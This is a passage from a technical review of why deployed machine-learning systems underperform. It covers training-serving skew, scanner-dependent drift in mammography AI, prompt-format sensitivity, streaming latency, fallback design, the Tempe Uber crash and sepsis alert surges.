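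Testing a model on data from after the training period, as Google recommends, is worthwhile but does not catch this mistake, because the analyst would build the later rows with the same faulty count. Labels need the same care as features. Abolfadl includes a label in training only if investigators had reached their verdict by the cutoff date, because a live team could not have trained on the label before the verdict.

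Even when a training job filters events by when they happened, its features can differ from those used live because some records arrive late. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *USDB*, describe this problem at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Suppose a user takes eight actions, and network delays hold up the records of the fourth and fifth. The recommendation model sees only the other six. A later training job that selects every action that happened before the recommendation will include all eight.

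ByteDance therefore also records the order in which actions arrive and leaves out those that arrived after the recommendation. Over a two-hour test, 97–100% of the rebuilt histories matched those the model had used, compared with 16–25% without this filter. A single different action counts as a mismatch, so most of the unmatched histories may have been nearly right. Zhu and colleagues report that models frequently improve in offline tests but do worse in live experiments. They say inconsistent histories are a primary cause, but do not measure how much of the loss these explain.

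### What the difference cost at DoorDash

The food delivery company DoorDash did measure the loss. *How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models* (Song, Miao and Kumar, 2024) describes a new neural network for ranking restaurant adverts, which used more than 40 new features. For each past advert, the training data contained the feature values from the day before. The team then tested the model on live traffic in a shadow run. The figures below show AUC, normally the same ranking measure as AUROC, relative to the existing model's result in September.

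| Traffic | Source of the new features | New model's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One week in June | Rebuilt offline from the day before | +2.1% |
| One week in September | Rebuilt offline from the day before | +2.05% |
| The same week in September | Actual live values | −1.8% |

The first two rows are almost identical, so the change in traffic between June and September explains very little. The last two rows use the same model and the same traffic, so the features are the likely cause of the 3.85 percentage point difference. The team saw no obvious outage in the service that logged the values.

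Most live values were two or three days old, and some were four. The rebuilt features used only the previous day's data, but they still broke point-in-time correctness because that data had not yet reached the live system. The existing pipeline could not have produced the 2.1% gain.

The live store also never deleted old entries. If a customer had no value in the latest update, the store kept serving the previous one, while the training data marked the value as missing. Song and colleagues assumed that any value more than four days old was such a leftover. By that measure, leftovers made up about 46% of the values for one feature, which described a customer's three-month history with a particular restaurant.

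As a quick fix, they built training data with older features and chose the delay that best reproduced live performance. This cut the gap between offline and live AUC from 4.3% to 0.76%. Part of the reduction probably came from lower offline AUC, which fell as the features got older, most sharply between one day and two. The fix gives a more realistic offline estimate and a better match between model and data, but it does not address the remaining differences.

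Song and colleagues think their earlier tree-based models were less affected because trees group values into ranges, so small differences often have no effect. Almeida also considers tree-based models robust to a few bad features. Trees may tolerate slightly stale values, but they don't handle all bad inputs well. In the Boston hospital records, the random forest, which is made of trees, lost the most performance when measurements went missing.

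### Logging what the model received

The most direct remedy is to save the features that the live model receives and train on them. The training data then cont. the same delays, rounding and missing values as the live data. Google reports "significant quality improvements" and simpler code after the YouTube home page switched to this method, but gives no figures.

A log also lets a team measure skew. At Nubank, engineers rebuild the features for past requests and compare them with the logged ones. Almeida shows an example chart in which a feature matches for about 90% of requests on one day and about 60% on another, although the average error is larger on the first day. He does not report how much accuracy or money Nubank has lost to skew. A mismatch doesn't show which value is wrong. For example, if a feature is always missing live but present in training, the training data may include information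 from after the request.

Full logs can take up a lot of storage. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes recommendation models at Meta that read thousands of a user's past actions. If the user makes 20 requests in a day, a full log stores nearly the same history 20 times. For the longest histories, storing and preparing the training data this way would have used more resources than the training itself.

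Meta now logs only recent actions and a short reference to the older history. It stores that history once and looks it up during training. This cut the volume of data written to the shared training set by 46.2%. For histories short enough to test both ways, models trained on rebuilt data did as well as those trained on full logs. ByteDance uses a similar method, which in one of its examples saves an average of 196 actions out of 2,950.

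The method depends on old records never changing, so it doesn't work for a value that the system overwrites, such as an account balance. Meta also removes actions connected with deleted accounts and posts, so a rebuilt history can differ from the one the model used, though an optional checksum can reveal this. *Lambda Learner* (2020) takes a simpler approach, logging only time-sensitive features and adding the stable ones later.

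Logging also slows development, because a new feature has no log yet. If the bank wants a year of examples, it has to record the feature for a year before training on it, or reconstruct the feature's past values and accept some skew. Song and colleagues see logging as the long-term solution at DoorDash, but they note that it causes this delay and puts extra load on their systems.

A training log has to record the features that the model itself receives in live use. According to daily.dev, a site that summarises technical articles, Pinterest found that new models for predicting purchases after an advert cut offline error by 20–45% but had neutral or negative results in live experiments. sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Bridging the Gap* (2026) explains that the training logs contained features that the live models lacked, such as counts of visits to outside sites over the past 1 to 90 days. Live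 error fell after Pinterest added these features to the live models, though neither summary gives the size of the improvement.

Even a perfect log records faulty values along with correct ones, which is how the −1 error codes entered the training data in the earlier Google example. If the bank trains a new model on n from a cache that is 30 minutes behind, the validation result will be accurate, but the model still can't use n to tell a burst of fraud from an unused card unless the cache is made faster.

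### Shared code and feature stores

Another remedy is to compute the feature with the same code in training and in live use. Google recommends this where possible and advises against using different programming languages for the two. Sharing code can mean rewriting code that already works, and some differences remain because training handles records in bulk while the live system handles them one at a time.

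To address this, Abolfadl writes each of his 29 features once, in a small special-purpose language, and automatically translates it into versions for historical tables, data streams and live requests. His tests compare the historical and live values for randomly generated events. They also replace every event from a chosen moment onwards and check that no feature computed for an earlier time changes, since a change would mean the feature had used later events.

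The tests found three faults that had passed code review:

- A count gave 1 instead of 0 for an account's first payment.
- The live code confused an account's outgoing payments with its incoming ones.
- The code for running totals could include other events from the same millisecond as the payment being scored.

Abolfadl says that all three errors would have inflated the reported performance, but he does not measure by how much. Only the third clearly uses information that the model should not have had. The other two look more like ordinary skew, although they support his point that people reading the code can easily miss such errors.

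Sharing code between training and live use does not prevent errors caused by stale data. In the fraud example, both use the same definition of n, but the live result is still wrong because the payments have not arrived.

A feature store manages features for many models. *Managing ML Pipelines* (2021) describes the usual design as two data stores, one for training and a faster one for live requests, with tools for matching records by time and measuring how fresh they are. *Managed Geo-Distributed Feature Store* (2023) argues that point-in-time retrieval is "complex and error prone" when teams write it by hand, so it makes sense to solve the problem once. However, a feature store adds another system that many models depend on.

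Almeida recommends using a feature store where possible, but seems too optimistic in saying that modern ones remove the need to worry about skew. The live half of DoorDash's feature store kept serving old values after they had disappeared from the training data.

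## Unintended variation in inputs and its effect on decisions

Even if a bank repairs its feeds and computes every feature with the same code, its model may still get different numbers for the same case, because any record depends on who or what made it. For example, two X-ray machines produce different images of the same breast, and two clerks type the same address differently. Upstream changes, such as a new coding scheme, are one cause of this input variation, but it also occurs when nothing has changed.

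### Where the variation comes from

Measuring devices are the best-documented source of unintended input variation, particularly mammography machines, which take X-ray images of the breast. A machine's raw image has more levels of brightness than a person can tell apart, so the manufacturer's software reduces the range, adjusts the contrast and may sharpen the image or remove noise (*Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*). Each manufacturer has its own software, and some suppliers adjust the settings to local preferences. AI companies mostly design their models for these processed images because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones for long. A model's input therefore depends on processing choices made for human viewers.

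*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 machines in the UK over about a year. It found seven models of machine, each with between two and seven software versions in use. One Siemens model had ten versions or settings of its image processing. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others up to 150%. The audit shows how much the inputs can vary, but it did not run an AI model on the images to measure the effect on the model's decisions.

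Data entry is another source of unintended variation. One clinic weighs its patients while another asks them for their weight, and a nurse may type 72 instead of 7.2. Typing errors are usually scattered across records, while differences in practice tend to affect many records from the same place. If staff at one bank branch enter monthly income where the others enter yearly income, the model gets one-twelfth of the correct figure for all of that branch's customers.

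Missing values can carry information. Doctors tend to order a blood test when they are worried about a patient, so a model may learn that a missing result suggests good health. If the laboratory's computer fails for a day, the missing results make the sickest patients look healthier to the model. Noisy values, such as readings from a loose sensor, carry no such information, but they make patients harder to tell apart.

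File formats and compression change inputs too. A phone app may shrink a photograph and store it as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail to save space. Text inputs vary in wording and layout. Two people can ask a language model the same question but punctuate it differently or list the possible answers in a different order.

### Scores that move together and scores that change order

Input variation can shift every score by a similar amount, or it can change how cases rank against each other. A new decision threshold can correct the shift but not the change in ranking.

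Suppose a model scores women who attend breast screening. The scores of healthy women follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of women with cancer follow the same distribution, shifted to a mean of 2.33. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the healthy women and 75% of those with cancer.

The ranking measure AUC (the AUROC of earlier sections) depends only on the distance d between the two curves:

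AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With d = 2.33, the AUC is 0.95.

Now an upgrade to the X-ray machine adds 0.6 to every score. A healthy woman whose score used to be 1.045 now reaches the threshold, so the system flags 14.8% of healthy women, about three times as many as before. The distance d has not changed, so the AUC is still 0.95, and a report that gives only the AUC would not show the fault.

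Suppose instead that the upgrade adds a random error to each score, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Both curves widen to a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.6²), or about 1.17, and overlap more.

| Situation | Healthy women flagged | Women with cancer flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade, threshold 1.645 | 5.0% | 75% | 0.95 |
| 0.6 added to every score, same threshold | 14.8% | 90% | 0.95 |
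| 0.6 added to every score, threshold raised to 2.245 | 5.0% | 75% | 0.95 |
| Random error, same threshold | 7.9% | 72% | 0.92 |
| Random error, threshold raised to 1.918 | 5.0% | 64% | 0.92 |

Raising the threshold exactly cancels the effect of the equal shift. With the random error, raising the threshold brings the false alarms back to 5%, but the system then misses more cancers than it did before the upgrade.

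A downward shift in scores is probably more dangerous than an upward one. If the upgrade lowered every score by 0.6, the system would flag only 1.2% of healthy women and 53% of those with cancer. The share of missed cancers would rise from 25% to 47%, but staff would have less work and little reason to complain.

The AUC stays the same under any change that keeps all cases in the same order, such as halving every score. It changes if only some machines get the upgrade, because this mixes shifted and unshifted scores. But if half the women in the example are examined on an upgraded machine, the overall AUC falls only from 0.950 to 0.943, which is easy to overlook.

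### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

Something similar happened in a study in north-east Scotland, which Clarisse de Vries led and published with colleagues in 2023. The University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?* summarises the work. Her team ran a commercial model, Mia, on the stored mammograms of 55,916 women who had attended routine screening between 2016 and 2019. Mia gives each woman a score between 0 and 1, and its manufacturer, Kheiron, had set a threshold of 0.1117 for recalling women for more tests.

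Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95. But at the preset threshold, it would have recalled 48.3% of the 45,444 women in the test set, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0% of all 55,916 women. All five mammography machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions models, and Kheiron had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic model.

The team gave Kheiron local mammograms with known outcomes, which it used to choose a new threshold of 0.2938. At this threshold, the monthly share of women Mia would recall jumped on four of the five machines, each at a different time. Image metadata linked the jumps to an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8, while Mia itself stayed the same.

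Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% with the old software and between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new software, roughly three times as high. The first human reader's rate showed no comparable rise. The machines were upgraded at different times, which is strong evidence that the upgrades caused the increase, because a change in the women attending is unlikely to have coincided with each machine's upgrade.

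Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it.

| Reader, on the 45,444 women in the test set | Women recalled | Screen-detected cancers recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 of 303 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 of 303 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 of 303 |

The preset threshold would have caught 21 more of these cancers, but it would also have recalled about 16,000 more women in whom screening had found no cancer, roughly 760 for each additional cancer caught. Even the lower recall rate of 13.0% is above the UK limit of 9%, which applies to two human readers and an arbitrator. Kheiron recommends using Mia together with human readers.

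Routine screening found all 303 cancers, so the comparison does not count any cancer that Mia flagged but both readers missed. Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 interval cancers, which doctors found between screening rounds. The main results give one AUC for both software versions together, so they do not show whether the upgrade also changed the order of the scores.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the literature up to 2025, concludes that a screening programme buys a specific version of a model, calibrated for specific hardware, and that both the version and the calibration can change during a contract. Several of the studies it covers did not report which version they tested.

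### The same service goes live

The screening service in Grampian then used a newer version of Mia on live cases. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this evaluation, called GEMINI, which covered 10,889 women between February and October 2023. Two people read every mammogram as usual. If Mia recommended a recall and the human readers did not, senior readers reviewed the images. These reviews found 11 cancers on top of the 106 that routine screening had found, an increase of 10.4%.

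The manufacturer recommended recalibrating Mia before the study began. Time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds based on earlier data from the same site. The team also paused all changes to the mammography machines' hardware and software during the study.

Mia recalled 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. On the scale of the worked example, this is a shift of about 0.07, far less than the 0.6 from the upgrade. The difference is about four standard errors, too large to be sampling error alone, but monthly rates in the earlier study had varied by more than that even without an upgrade. De Vries and colleagues suggest natural variation or a change in the machines' software before the study began. The machines now ran version 1.10, and Mia had also moved from version 2 to version 3, which is another possible cause.

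Pausing upgrades was a sensible way to protect a seven-month study, but a screening service can't do it for ten years because machines need repairs, security updates and eventually replacement. Mackenzie and colleagues found between two and six software versions in use at the same time on Hologic machines that one physics department had tested over 14 years. A service would need to recheck the threshold whenever a version changes, and de Vries and colleagues note that rechecking takes time and requires approvals.

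GEMINI also had missing inputs. An old coding error ended a computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity, so Mia never received the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of those eligible, and these women missed the extra check. The missing cases probably did not distort the study's results, because the human readers recalled similar shares of affected and unaffected women and found cancer at almost the same rate in both groups.

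The Grampian evidence covers one region and one model. The University of Glasgow describes a follow-up trial, due to start in autumn 2025, to test several models on 660,000 women across the UK.

### Other machines and other models

Google's mammography model had a similar problem with its threshold. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the model on stored mammograms from 115,973 women and then in a shadow run at 12 London sites. They set the live thresholds using data about eight years old. The model flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service, where the first human readers recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where they recalled 5.3%.

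After about two weeks, the team adjusted both thresholds, and the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The team had aimed to stay within two percentage points of the first reader, but the model's rate at the second service was still more than five points higher. The AUC, measured for each breast separately, was 0.98 on both the stored and the live images.

Unlike the Scottish upgrade, this shift has no single clear cause. Kelly and colleagues point to newer machines, human readers who had become more selective, and a different mix of cases. The machines may well have contributed, because in the stored data the model flagged 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Grampian, and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. These were different women, so differences between the two groups could explain some of the gap.

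In a Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) compared machines from three manufacturers within one screening programme. They used a commercial model that scores mammograms from 0 to 100. The typical score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines. The researchers first applied a threshold of 23 to all the women, then chose a separate threshold for each type of machine.

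| Machine | Women flagged, one threshold | Cancers flagged, one threshold | Women flagged, own threshold | Cancers flagged, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 12.9% | 65 of 74 |
| GE | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 17.2% | 19 of 21 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 8.4% | 27 of 35 |

With a single threshold, a woman's chance of being flagged depended heavily on which machine was used, and the model missed about a third of the cancers on the Philips machines. Separate thresholds helped and also reduced the total number of flags by almost a third.

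Blum and colleagues conclude that the model did poorly on Philips machines even with a threshold set for them, and that a programme may have to stop using AI on some machines. This would mean that the order of the scores had changed as well as their level. That is plausible because the model's training images came mostly from other manufacturers, but the evidence is weak. The Philips threshold flags fewer women, so it would be expected to miss more cancers, and there were only 35 cancers to detect. The average of the share of cancers flagged and the share of healthy women not flagged was 84.6% on Philips machines, not far below the 86.8% on GE machines. The team also chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, which makes all of these results look somewhat better than they would on new cases.

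There is clearer evidence of changes in how models rank cases when the inputs differ much more from the training data. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* reports AUC losses of 0.2 to 0.3 on images from other sensors and countries. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of cancers the models caught fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. Changing the threshold cannot recover this loss. The women differed as well as the sensors, so the equipment explains only part of it.

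### Errors in tables of data

With tabular data, researchers can introduce errors deliberately and keep everything else the same. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) removed features from the test data of many kinds of model. Performance fell roughly in proportion to how important the missing features were to the prediction, so a model can lose an unimportant column with little harm.

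Errors can also be harmless because they rarely move a case across the threshold. In the simplified fraud model from the previous section, the bank declines a payment if the card has had five or more other attempts in the past 24 hours. If a fault adds one to every count, every input is wrong, but the decision changes only for cards with exactly four other attempts.

Overall accuracy can hide a large effect on a rare decision. If one legitimate payment in 200 comes from a card with four attempts, the fault changes only 0.5% of decisions on legitimate payments. But if the bank used to decline 0.2% of legitimate payments by mistake, it now declines 0.7%, three and a half times as many.

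The effect of input errors also depends on whether the training data had the same errors. A model trained on unreliable income figures has probably learned to give them little weight, while one trained on carefully cleaned figures may rely on them heavily, so it can lose more accuracy when the live figures contain errors.

### Wording and layout in prompts

Language models take text as input, so a layout change that a person would hardly notice still changes the input. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied formatting such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between a question and its answer, while keeping the meaning the same. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a task differed by 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats. The models tested are now old.

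Part of the measured effect of prompt changes may come from how researchers mark the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models with twelve prompt templates. Results varied much less across templates when another language model judged whether an answer was correct than when a program looked for an exact match. An exact-match program can mark "the second option" wrong when the expected answer is "B", even though both mean the same thing.

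This is a good objection to many benchmark results, but it is weaker for a pipeline. If the next program accepts only "B", the system fails when the model answers "the second option", however sensible that answer is. Validation should therefore also measure whether the model words its answers as the pipeline requires.

Some changes in wording also shift decisions in one direction. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) added typing errors, extra spaces and uncertain or colourful language to patients' messages to language models, without changing the medical facts. The models became about 7–9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. This resembles the shift in the worked example, but it is greater for people who write in a certain way.

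### Whether artificial errors predict real ones

The best-known artificial tests are for images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 kinds of damage to a standard set of photographs, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. It compared each model's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The newer ResNet-50 lost much of its advantage on the damaged photographs, where it made 77% as many errors as AlexNet, compared with 55% on clean ones.

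Models have improved a great deal since then. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reported about 34% on the same test. A good result on this benchmark is therefore no longer unusual, and it provides little evidence of whether a particular model can handle a particular hospital's machines.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions, some artificial and some natural, such as new photographs that other researchers had collected. Models that stayed accurate on artificially damaged images were mostly no more accurate under the natural conditions than their accuracy on standard test images would predict. If this holds generally, a team could learn almost nothing about live performance from artificial tests, even if its model passed them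 all.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) found in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that training on artificially altered images helped with real changes in texture and fine image detail, but not with some other changes, such as photographs from a different country. An upgrade that sharpens an X-ray image is closer to a change in texture and detail, so artificial tests are probably more useful for it than for a new population of patients.

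An artificial test is also more convincing if it copies a recorded difference. Mackenzie and colleagues show two images of a test object, a block with breast-like structures, taken on the same Fujifilm machine before and after an update. The X-ray settings were almost the same, but the second image had visibly more contrast. A team could apply that change in contrast to stored mammograms and count how many decisions change. De Vries and colleagues suggest using realistic artificial breasts to check a model after a machine changes. However, Mackenzie and colleagues caution that processing software may treat real breast tissue differently from a test object.

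## What real-time and automatic operation adds

Most of the faults described so far could also harm a model that runs once a month and whose results a person checks. A real-time model can also fail because its output is late or an input hasn't arrived. If the system acts on outputs that nobody has reviewed, a fault can affect thousands of decisions before anyone stops it.

### Correct answers about a world that has moved

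Suppose a self-driving car's camera takes a picture of a van crossing the road at 10 metres per second. A detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in images, takes 0.7 seconds to find the van. By then the van has moved seven metres. An ordinary test would still count the box as correct, because it compares the box with the picture it came from.

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) proposed a measure called streaming accuracy in *Towards Streaming Perception*. At each time t, it compares the latest output finished before t with the true positions of the objects at t. If the detector is still processing a new image, the measure uses its previous output. Streaming accuracy therefore includes the losses from late outputs that the three brackets in the first section leave out.

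The team tested detectors on 24 driving videos at 30 frames per second. They measured performance with average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and places their boxes more accurately.

| Detector | Time per frame | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, ordinary test | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| Same detector, streaming test | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector on very small images, streaming test | 31 ms | 6.0 |
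| Medium-speed detector, streaming test | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Same, with better timing | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| Same, with better timing and forecasts of movement | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| Same, on larger images | 93 ms | 17.8 |

Engineers often require a detector to finish before the next frame arrives, in this case within 33 milliseconds. A fast detector met this limit only by using images so small that it missed almost every small object, so it did about as badly as the slowest detector. The best detectors skipped some frames.

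The forecasts helped most. They use each object's recent movement to estimate where it is now, and they take less than two milliseconds.

A detector that takes longer than one frame interval can sometimes produce more current output by waiting for the next frame than by starting immediately on the latest one available. Suppose frames arrive at times 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the detector needs 1.7 intervals for each. It finishes frame 0 at time 1.7. If it starts on frame 1 immediately, it finishes at 3.4, so at time 4 its latest output is three frames old. If it waits for frame 2, it finishes at 3.7, and at time 4 its latest output is two frames old.

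Adding processors doesn't necessarily help much. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, unlimited graphics processors raised the best average precision only from 17.8 to 20.3. *Chanakya* (2021) explains that extra processors let a system handle more frames per second but don't shorten the time each frame takes.

These detectors and processors are now old, so we can infer little about a current system from the fall from 38.0 to 6.2. Later researchers have built the forecast into the detector. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) notes that a detector that finishes within one frame interval is always scored against the next frame, which makes that frame a fixed target to predict. *Bend the Clock* (2026) similarly predicts where objects will be when the output becomes available, but for cameras that record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures.

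Faster processors have not eliminated processing delays, partly because people use them on larger inputs. *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) deals with drone images so large that each takes seconds to process. Many tests still ignore the delay. *SPARK* (2026) points out that nuScenes, a driving dataset that researchers use to compare detectors, does not measure latency (the time from input to output). But *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduces a streaming test built from nuScenes images.

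### Inputs that miss the deadline

A timeout is a limit on how long a system waits for a reply from another system. Suppose the bank has to answer a shop within 100 milliseconds and waits at most 60 milliseconds for the supplier's risk rating. If the rating is late, the system scores the payment using a default value instead. A longer timeout would let the model use the actual rating more often, but more of the bank's answers would be late.

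An average response time can hide this problem. If the supplier answers 98% of requests in 30 milliseconds and the rest in 530, the average is only 40 milliseconds, but 2% of payments are scored without a rating. *Input Resolution Matters* (2026) criticizes average latency in object detection for the same reason and recommends describing the whole distribution.

The 2% are unlikely to be a random sample, because a supplier is probably slowest when shops are busiest, and a database may take longest to look up the customers with the most records. The stored data used for validation normally has none of these gaps.

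Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose a customer blocks her card at 14:02 and unblocks it at 14:05, but the second message arrives first. A system that keeps whichever message arrived last will leave the card blocked. It can avoid this by comparing event times and ignoring the older event. But a feature such as the time between two payments needs both events, so the system has to wait for late messages or accept that some values will be wrong.

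### Letting an action through or blocking it

When the model returns no output, the fallback can either allow the action (failing open) or block it (failing closed). The better choice depends on how harmful it would be to wrongly allow or block an action, and how often each mistake would happen.

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a fraud costs the bank £300, and blocking an honest payment costs it £2 in lost business. Letting every payment through costs an average of 30p per payment, while blocking every payment costs almost £2. The bank should therefore block a payment only if its chance of being fraudulent is above 2/302, or about 0.7%.

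Blocking may be the better fallback for a £5,000 transfer to a new recipient. If one in 200 such transfers is fraudulent and the bank bears the loss, letting them through costs an average of £25 each, so blocking is cheaper unless a wrongly blocked transfer costs the bank about £25 or more. Asking the customer to confirm the transfer is probably better than either. The fallback should therefore depend on the type of payment. It should also depend on how long the failure lasts, since customers may forgive one declined payment but not a whole day of them.

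A fallback is most useful if it doesn't depend on the part that failed. In the GEMINI breast-screening evaluation, two human readers still read the images that never reached the model. A moving car is harder to protect this way, because both continuing and braking suddenly can cause a crash.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

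The system predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions. Whenever it assigned a new type, it discarded the earlier positions, leaving only one, which doesn't show speed or direction. It assumed that an object of unknown type was stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road away from a crossing only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

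| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
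| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 70% of gravitational acceleration) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³.

In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay was meant to let the system check the hazard and the operator take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

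When the second ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car was going 39 mph when it hit her.

The failure to predict her path probably mattered more than the second during which the system suppressed braking. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. Even if it had started braking at once, within Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

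Uber later simulated the crash with newer software. The system classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid her. The result comes from Uber's own simulation, and because the company had changed several things at once, it does not show how much keeping the tracking history alone would have helped.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, which left the operator as the main fallback. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

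Uber then changed the software to keep the tracking history after a reclassification, stopped suppressing braking, and left Volvo's system on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45, so that result may not hold at higher speeds.

### How many decisions a fault reaches

The danger in Tempe developed within seconds, but a fault in a payment system can go on affecting decisions for hours or days. The number of decisions affected is

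N = r × s × T

where r is the number of decisions per second, s is the share that the fault affects, and T is the time in seconds that people take to detect and stop it. Suppose the bank makes 50 decisions a second, and a fault affects 2% of them for three hours. Then N = 50 × 0.02 × 10,800 = 10,800.

Obvious and silent failures differ most in the time T. Paul and Nandy report average detection times of 12 minutes for a crash and 4.2 days for a silent failure. At the same rate and share, detection time alone would result in 720 affected decisions for the crash and about 363,000 for the silent failure. If a team waits for outcomes to reveal the fault, the label delay can add weeks.

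T also includes the time to stop the fault. An engineer who notices a problem within ten minutes may still need hours to find someone allowed to switch the model off. A team can reduce s by releasing each change to a small share of traffic first, whereas Cloudflare sent a new feature file to its whole network every five minutes.

The formula assumes that the rate and share stay constant. Its count of affected decisions includes some that are still correct, because a model often makes the same decision with a faulty input as with a correct one. It also treats a declined payment for coffee and a declined payment for a hospital bill equally, so a team needs to estimate the harm per decision separately.

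### What a human overseer can catch

At 50 decisions a second, the bank makes 180,000 an hour. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each decision can check 120 an hour, so checking them all would require 1,500 reviewers working at once.

One reviewer could instead check a random sample of 360 decisions in three hours. About seven of them would be affected by the fault. Whether she notices them depends on the kind of fault. She would probably question a £24,000 payment in a coffee shop, but a count of zero from a stale cache looks the same as a correct count of zero for a card that nobody has used.

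Someone monitoring a bank's fraud model may notice a fault from a change in the share of payments declined. If the bank normally declines 1% of payments and a fault makes it wrongly decline another 2%, the rate triples and a simple chart will show it. But if the fault makes the bank approve fraudulent payments that it used to stop, the rate may fall only from 1.0% to 0.95%, which looks like normal variation.

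The NTSB's review of research on automation also concludes that people are very poor at monitoring systems that usually work, and that they detect failures less well when failures are rare. Improving a model can therefore make its human overseer less effective. The operator in Tempe looked down for nearly a third of the trip, including 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass along the same road. Uber's cameras recorded this behaviour, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos.

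### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

Hospitals using the Epic Sepsis Model had a different problem with human oversight when COVID-19 arrived. The model estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when its score reaches a threshold. Staff decide how to respond, but the alerts are automatic and each one takes their attention.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts that a sepsis model would generate at a threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day. They compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

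| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. At the old alert rate, the remaining patients would have produced about 620 alerts a day, less than half the actual number.

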